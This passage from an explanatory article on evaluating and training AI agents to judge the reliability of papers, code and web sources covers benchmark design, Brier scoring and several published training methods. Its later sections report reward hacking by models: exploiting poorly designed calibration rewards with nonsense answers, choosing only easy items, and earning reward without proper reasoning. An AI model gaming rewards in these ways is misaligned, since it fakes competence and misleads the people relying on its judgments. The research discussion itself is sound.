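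Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 54%, it gives about 22 wrong answers and declines 18 questions, so 73% of its answers are right. With a rate of 12%, it gives about 5 wrong answers, and 92% of its answers are right. The model gives the same number of correct answers in both cases, but its answers are much more reliable in the second.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, though. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore scores accuracy and guessing separately in its overall index.

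### What a test for papers and code needs

A test of how well agents judge papers and code should use observed outcomes: whether a finding replicated, whether a journal retracted the paper, or whether the code produced the published number. It should have agents predict each outcome separately, because SCORE found little agreement between reproducibility and replicability. The Center for Open Science's prediction contest already used replication outcomes to score the probabilities that teams gave.

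Rare outcomes, such as retractions, are hard to test with a realistic sample. If one paper in 500 is retracted, the sample would need 50,000 papers to include 100 retractions. Designers could instead use a sample in which half the papers are retracted, but they would have to tell the agent the proportion. Otherwise, an agent that correctly believes retractions are rare would look badly calibrated.

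The outcomes must also be newer than the model's training data, or the model may remember them. SCORE published its main results in April 2026, so they aren't a fair test for models trained on later text. The agent's search tool needs the same cutoff, because a live search could find a retraction notice. Reruns are the easiest source of new outcomes, because designers can run newly published code for a few dollars a paper and keep the results private. Replications usually take much longer.

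Some items should come in pairs that differ only in their metadata, as in the experiment that swapped papers' prestige. If the agent gives probabilities, designers can measure how much weight it puts on the metadata as well as whether its choice changes. Suppose an agent gives a paper a 49% chance of replicating when it appears as a preprint and 70% when the same text carries a famous journal's name. The odds rise from 0.96 to 2.33, so the agent treats the journal's name as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If the true ratio is near 1, the agent is giving the name far too much weight. Designers should run each version several times to measure random variation, and leave the altered version out of the Brier score because no such paper exists.

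The agent should also be able to answer "unknown". The test can score that answer as if the agent had given the base rate, which neither rewards nor punishes it for declining. Publishing how often each agent answers "unknown" would reveal any that rarely commit to a judgment.

It would also help to ask the agent for a probability after it sees the search results, after it reads the paper, and after it runs any checks. The changes in its score would show how much it learned at each step.

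Scoring by probability gives the agent a reason to be honest. If it believes a source has a probability *p* of holding up but reports *q*, its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the agent expects its best score when it reports what it believes.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

In this invented test, a source "held up" if a finding replicated, a paper went two years without a retraction, or a program reproduced its published result. Each agent gives the probability that the source will hold up, and a probability above 50% counts as a prediction that it will.

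| Item | Held up? | Agent A | Squared error | Agent B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Finding 2 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Finding 3 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Finding 4 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Paper 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Paper 2 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Paper 3 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
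| Program 1 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Program 2 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Program 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.156 | | 0.273 |

Both agents were right about seven items and wrong about the same three. But B scored worse than an agent that gives 50% every time, which would score 0.25. If B had given 70% and 30% instead of 95% and 5%, matching its real accuracy, it would have scored 0.21. A scored even better than that because it was least confident about the three items it got wrong.

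The difference matters to a user who cites or runs any source rated above 90%. With B's ratings, that user would rely on six sources, two of which fail. A rates no source above 90%, so the user would know to check further.

Ten items are too few to show that A is the better forecaster, since its lead depends on three mistakes. If the same pattern continued, a test would need about 50 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

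## Training models to weigh sources

Developers could also train an agent's judgment on the outcomes used to test it. Attempts to change a model's behavior after training have had mixed results. Models told to ignore prestige are still partly swayed by it, and removing a model's internal direction for authority nearly solved the problem in only one of five models. To train a model to judge sources, researchers have to define a good judgment, and their definitions differ widely.

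### Credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, proposed an early method called credibility-aware generation. It labels each retrieved document and trains the model to use the labels:

1. A search tool scores how closely each document matches the question, and software converts the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labeled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that takes the labels into account.
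3. A second model trains on the questions and labeled documents, with the explanations as the answers to imitate.

The researchers tested the method on a news quiz with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Three-quarters of the articles in the quiz were fake.

| Model | Articles only | Articles with labels | After training, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
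| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Much of LLaMA's improvement probably came from practice at answering questions from documents. A version trained on similar data without labels or explanations scored 38.3% when the test included labels, so the credibility training added only about 6 points. On questions where some retrieved articles were out of date, the credibility training added 24 points.

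The quiz tests only whether a model can use labels, because the researchers created the fake articles and labeled them all as low. On the open web, an agent would have to produce the labels itself. The training labels measured only relevance, so the fake bixonimania trial would have received a high label for a question about bixonimania. Better labels raised accuracy from 34.0% to 62.6% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents. These labels marked exactly the passages that contained the evidence. But a model that has learned to trust labels will probably be easier to mislead with wrong ones.

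### Agreement among documents

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility without human labels or any further training of the model. They assume that credible documents tend to resemble one another. Their method represents the meaning of each document as a list of numbers and measures the squared distance δ between each pair. For documents *i*, *j* and *k*, the estimated squared distance of *i* from an imaginary true document is

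$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\right)$$

The credibility score is 1/*d_i*. This works if the documents' errors are independent, because the squared distance between two documents is then the sum of their squared distances from the truth.

Suppose an official record, a news report and a blog post have squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the truth, and the squared distances between them are 3, 5 and 6. The formula ranks them correctly. If a lightly edited copy of the blog post replaces the news report, the squared distance between the two posts is 0.2, and each post's squared distance from the record is 5. The formula then estimates the blog post's squared distance from the truth as ½(0.2 + 5 − 5) = 0.1, although it is still 4.

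| Documents | Score of the record | Score of the second document | Score of the blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, news report, blog post | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Record, copy of the blog post, blog post | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable, which they consider rare. But it can also rate copies of a false account as more reliable than independent accounts when the copies are a minority. Suppose three independent accounts are each 3 from the truth, and two copies of a false account are each 4 from it and 0.2 from each other. Averaging the formula over every possible trio gives an estimated distance from the truth of 3.65 for each independent account and 2.05 for each copy.

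Conflicting sources are also common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 25% of open-domain questions turned up contradictory evidence.

The method usually helped on standard question sets. When the researchers added its scores to the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents, rose from 43.0% to 50.0%, but Gemma 7B's fell from 26.6% to 22.6%.

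### A rating for each type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a simpler rule to rank search results:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s)$$

Here sim(*q*, *d*) is the similarity between the query and the document, and λ(*s*) is a reliability rating for the type of source. The researchers set the ratings by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

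A test of the rule used ten health queries and 120 documents, ten of which contained misleading medical claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. Across all ten queries, misleading documents filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16.

For two queries, one about cancer screening and one about how well treatments work, the number of misleading documents in the top five rose from one to two. The researchers suggest that the ratings had pushed down harmless documents from other low-rated sources. For example, a misleading user post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.32 and ranks above a harmless AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.27.

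The misleading documents in this test all had low ratings, so the rule was likely to do well. Passing off an AI-generated page as a peer-reviewed paper would more than triple its score, and the researchers found that documents with faked source labels were harder to keep out. Even when the labels are accurate, a rule that gives every peer-reviewed paper the same rating can't distinguish those that replicate from those that don't.

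### Learning from journals' decisions

A model could instead learn from journals' decisions how to tell papers apart. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict the prestige of the journal that published each study.

Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but left out its methods, results, authors and journal. For each field, they trained models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches, then had them predict the tiers of other articles, all published after June 2025, from their pitches. Each tier supplied a quarter of the test, so guessing would score 25%.

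The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the researchers also tested journal editors and editorial board members.

| Who predicted the tier in management | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| 48 experts, majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| The same experts individually, on average | 36.2% |
| 11 frontier models, on average | 31.1% |

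The trained models' confidence also indicated which of their predictions to trust. Across the eight fields, the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average.

Gong and colleagues call this ability scientific taste. They argue that individual reviewers are unreliable, but that thousands of their decisions together form a consistent judgment. They think a model can learn this judgment from examples even if no reviewer can put it into words. The results do show that journals' choices follow patterns that experts struggle to reproduce.

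Those patterns may have little to do with whether a finding is true. A careful study and a fabricated one on the same question could have the same pitch, because the pitch contains no methods or results. The model therefore can't have learned to judge whether a study's evidence supports its claims.

The models trained on management also scored only 32% to 38% on average in the other seven fields. This suggests that they learned what management journals tend to publish rather than a general sense of quality, which should carry over better. The evidence isn't decisive, because what makes a good research question may differ between fields.

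Gong and colleagues argue that the models don't rely on superficial cues, because the same models score near chance before training, but they could have learned such cues in training. For example, if the top psychology journals favor certain topics, a model could score well just by learning which ones. When the researchers shortened the pitches, the small GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it relied heavily on details of the full pitches. The larger GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

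The value of this training for an agent depends on how well journal tier indicates that a paper's findings are true. Suppose tier correlates with replication at 0.08, the median for SCORE's indicators, and the model's predictions correlate with tier at 0.8. Unless the pitches contain other information about replication, the predictions would correlate with it at only about 0.06. Gong and colleagues describe tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work and warn that models may inherit its bias toward incremental research.

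The evidence so far suggests that this training mainly teaches models what editors prefer. A model trained this way could help an author choose a journal, but an agent shouldn't use it to decide which findings to believe. A better test would compare papers from the same journal tier. If the model rated papers that later replicated above those that didn't, it would have learned something about quality beyond what the journal's name indicates.

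Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on citations instead. The models had to pick the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, using only titles and abstracts. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on venue prestige and authors' networks, though journals' decisions may also depend on who the authors are.

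Both methods could also make hiding a paper's metadata ineffective as a remedy for authority bias. They teach a model to recognize from the text alone which papers reach famous journals or attract citations, so prestige could still influence its choices.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Another approach is to have the model state a probability and reward it based on the outcome. The Brier score suits this because, unlike a reward for right answers, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning it rewards honest forecasts.

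Suppose a model estimates that a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, so it predicts that the finding will replicate and gives a probability. One reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other is the same reward minus the Brier score.

| Stated probability | Expected right-or-wrong reward | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 |
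| 90% | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The right-or-wrong reward is the same in every row, so the model gets no more reward for reporting 70% than for reporting 100%. This reward also discourages the model from varying its answer. If the model predicted success in 70% of its runs and failure in the other 30%, its expected reward would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.70 if it always predicted success. *SanSi* (2026) also points out that such a reward is largest when the model puts all its probability on one answer.

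When a model chooses its own answer to a question, it can avoid any Brier penalty by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer with 60% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.24. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding 1 to the score for a correct answer. The best answer then scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and the nonsense answer still scores 0.

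The relative weight of the two parts matters. With double weight on the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, so nonsense would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to exploit poorly designed rewards in this way. The problem doesn't arise when the question is fixed, such as whether a particular paper will replicate, but an agent that chooses which papers to rate could improve its score by picking only the ones it is sure about.

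Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on questions for which they had removed some of the relevant documents. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
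| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on new kinds of questions, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy there was still large, at 21 percentage points. Training with the right-or-wrong reward made calibration on those questions worse than it was without training.

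### Training on real outcomes

Researchers already train models this way to forecast world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model thousands of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, along with news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, a measure of forecast error. On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which averaged seven runs, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The model was still well behind Polymarket's human traders, whose prices scored 0.151.

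A proper scoring rule didn't guarantee sensible forecasts. One standard training algorithm divides the rewards for each question by how much they vary, which shrinks the penalty for rare large mistakes. With this step, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, the share fell to 7.9%, though some answers contained gibberish.

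Later systems also train how agents search for evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) has agents search the web and forecast events that haven't happened yet, then rewards them once the outcome is known. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses an event's outcome to train the decisions an agent made on several earlier dates. This kind of training would suit a research agent because it rewards useful checks. If reading a paper moves an agent from a 50% guess to a calibrated 73% forecast, its expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.20.

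Training models to predict research results is at an earlier stage. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better, and frontier models without special training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tried reinforcement learning alone on a similar task, but the model repeatedly found ways to earn the reward without proper reasoning, so the researchers had to train it on examples of reasoning first.

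### Scarce and leaked outcomes

Turtel and colleagues had 10,000 real questions to train on and generated another 100,000. By contrast, SCORE completed replications of only 164 papers. Researchers would need about 1,200 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a single signal that correlates with replication at 0.08, and a model has to learn many signals at once.

Small samples also make results hard to interpret. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. If replication counts as the positive result, predicting that all 14 studies would replicate scores 78%.

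A model trained on few outcomes can also learn from luck. If a finding with a 30% chance of replicating does replicate, a forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01, while the accurate forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49. Luck evens out over thousands of cases, but not over a few dozen. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize whatever happened.

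Most of the replication outcomes come from social science, so a model trained on them may learn that field's base rate and reporting habits. Other fields can supply outcomes, but producing them can take a lot of computing time. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) collected over 2,600 results of AI experiments, which took more than 171,000 hours on high-end chips, or about 65 hours each. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments improved their predictions of new ones. Rerunning published code takes far fewer resources, but an agent trained only on reruns would learn to predict whether results can be reproduced and might treat reproducible results as true.

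Many of the existing outcomes may also have leaked into models' training data, even where the data doesn't state them directly. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that any text written after the forecast date can carry information about what happened. For example, later papers might call a failed finding "controversial". When the training data gives away an outcome, a model can earn a high reward without learning to judge evidence.

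Holtdirk and colleagues checked for memorization by asking Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 SCORE papers. It reported recalling 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.20 of the original. This suggests it had not memorized the numbers, but it could still have learned from its training data that a famous finding had failed to replicate.

Training only on outcomes that are still unknown, as *FutureWorld* does, avoids most leaks. This works well for events that resolve within days, but a replication can take years. Designers also have to wait the full period for every paper. If they label papers by whether a journal retracts them within two years but collect the labels after six months, the only papers with final labels will be the retracted ones. Turtel and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by testing only on questions that were due to close before they built the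 dataset.

Even a well-trained model will face authors who adapt to it. If it learns that sound papers tend to describe robustness checks, authors can add such a description to weak papers. Software can automate this. Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model, which learned to write research ideas that the judge rated more highly. Anyone with access to an agent's rating model could use it in the same way to revise an abstract and raise its rating.

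Retraining on new outcomes would help an agent catch misleading papers, but only after some had received high ratings. Designers can make the ratings harder to exploit by training the agent to run its own checks, such as testing a program on the user's data, because authors can't change those results just by rewriting the paper.
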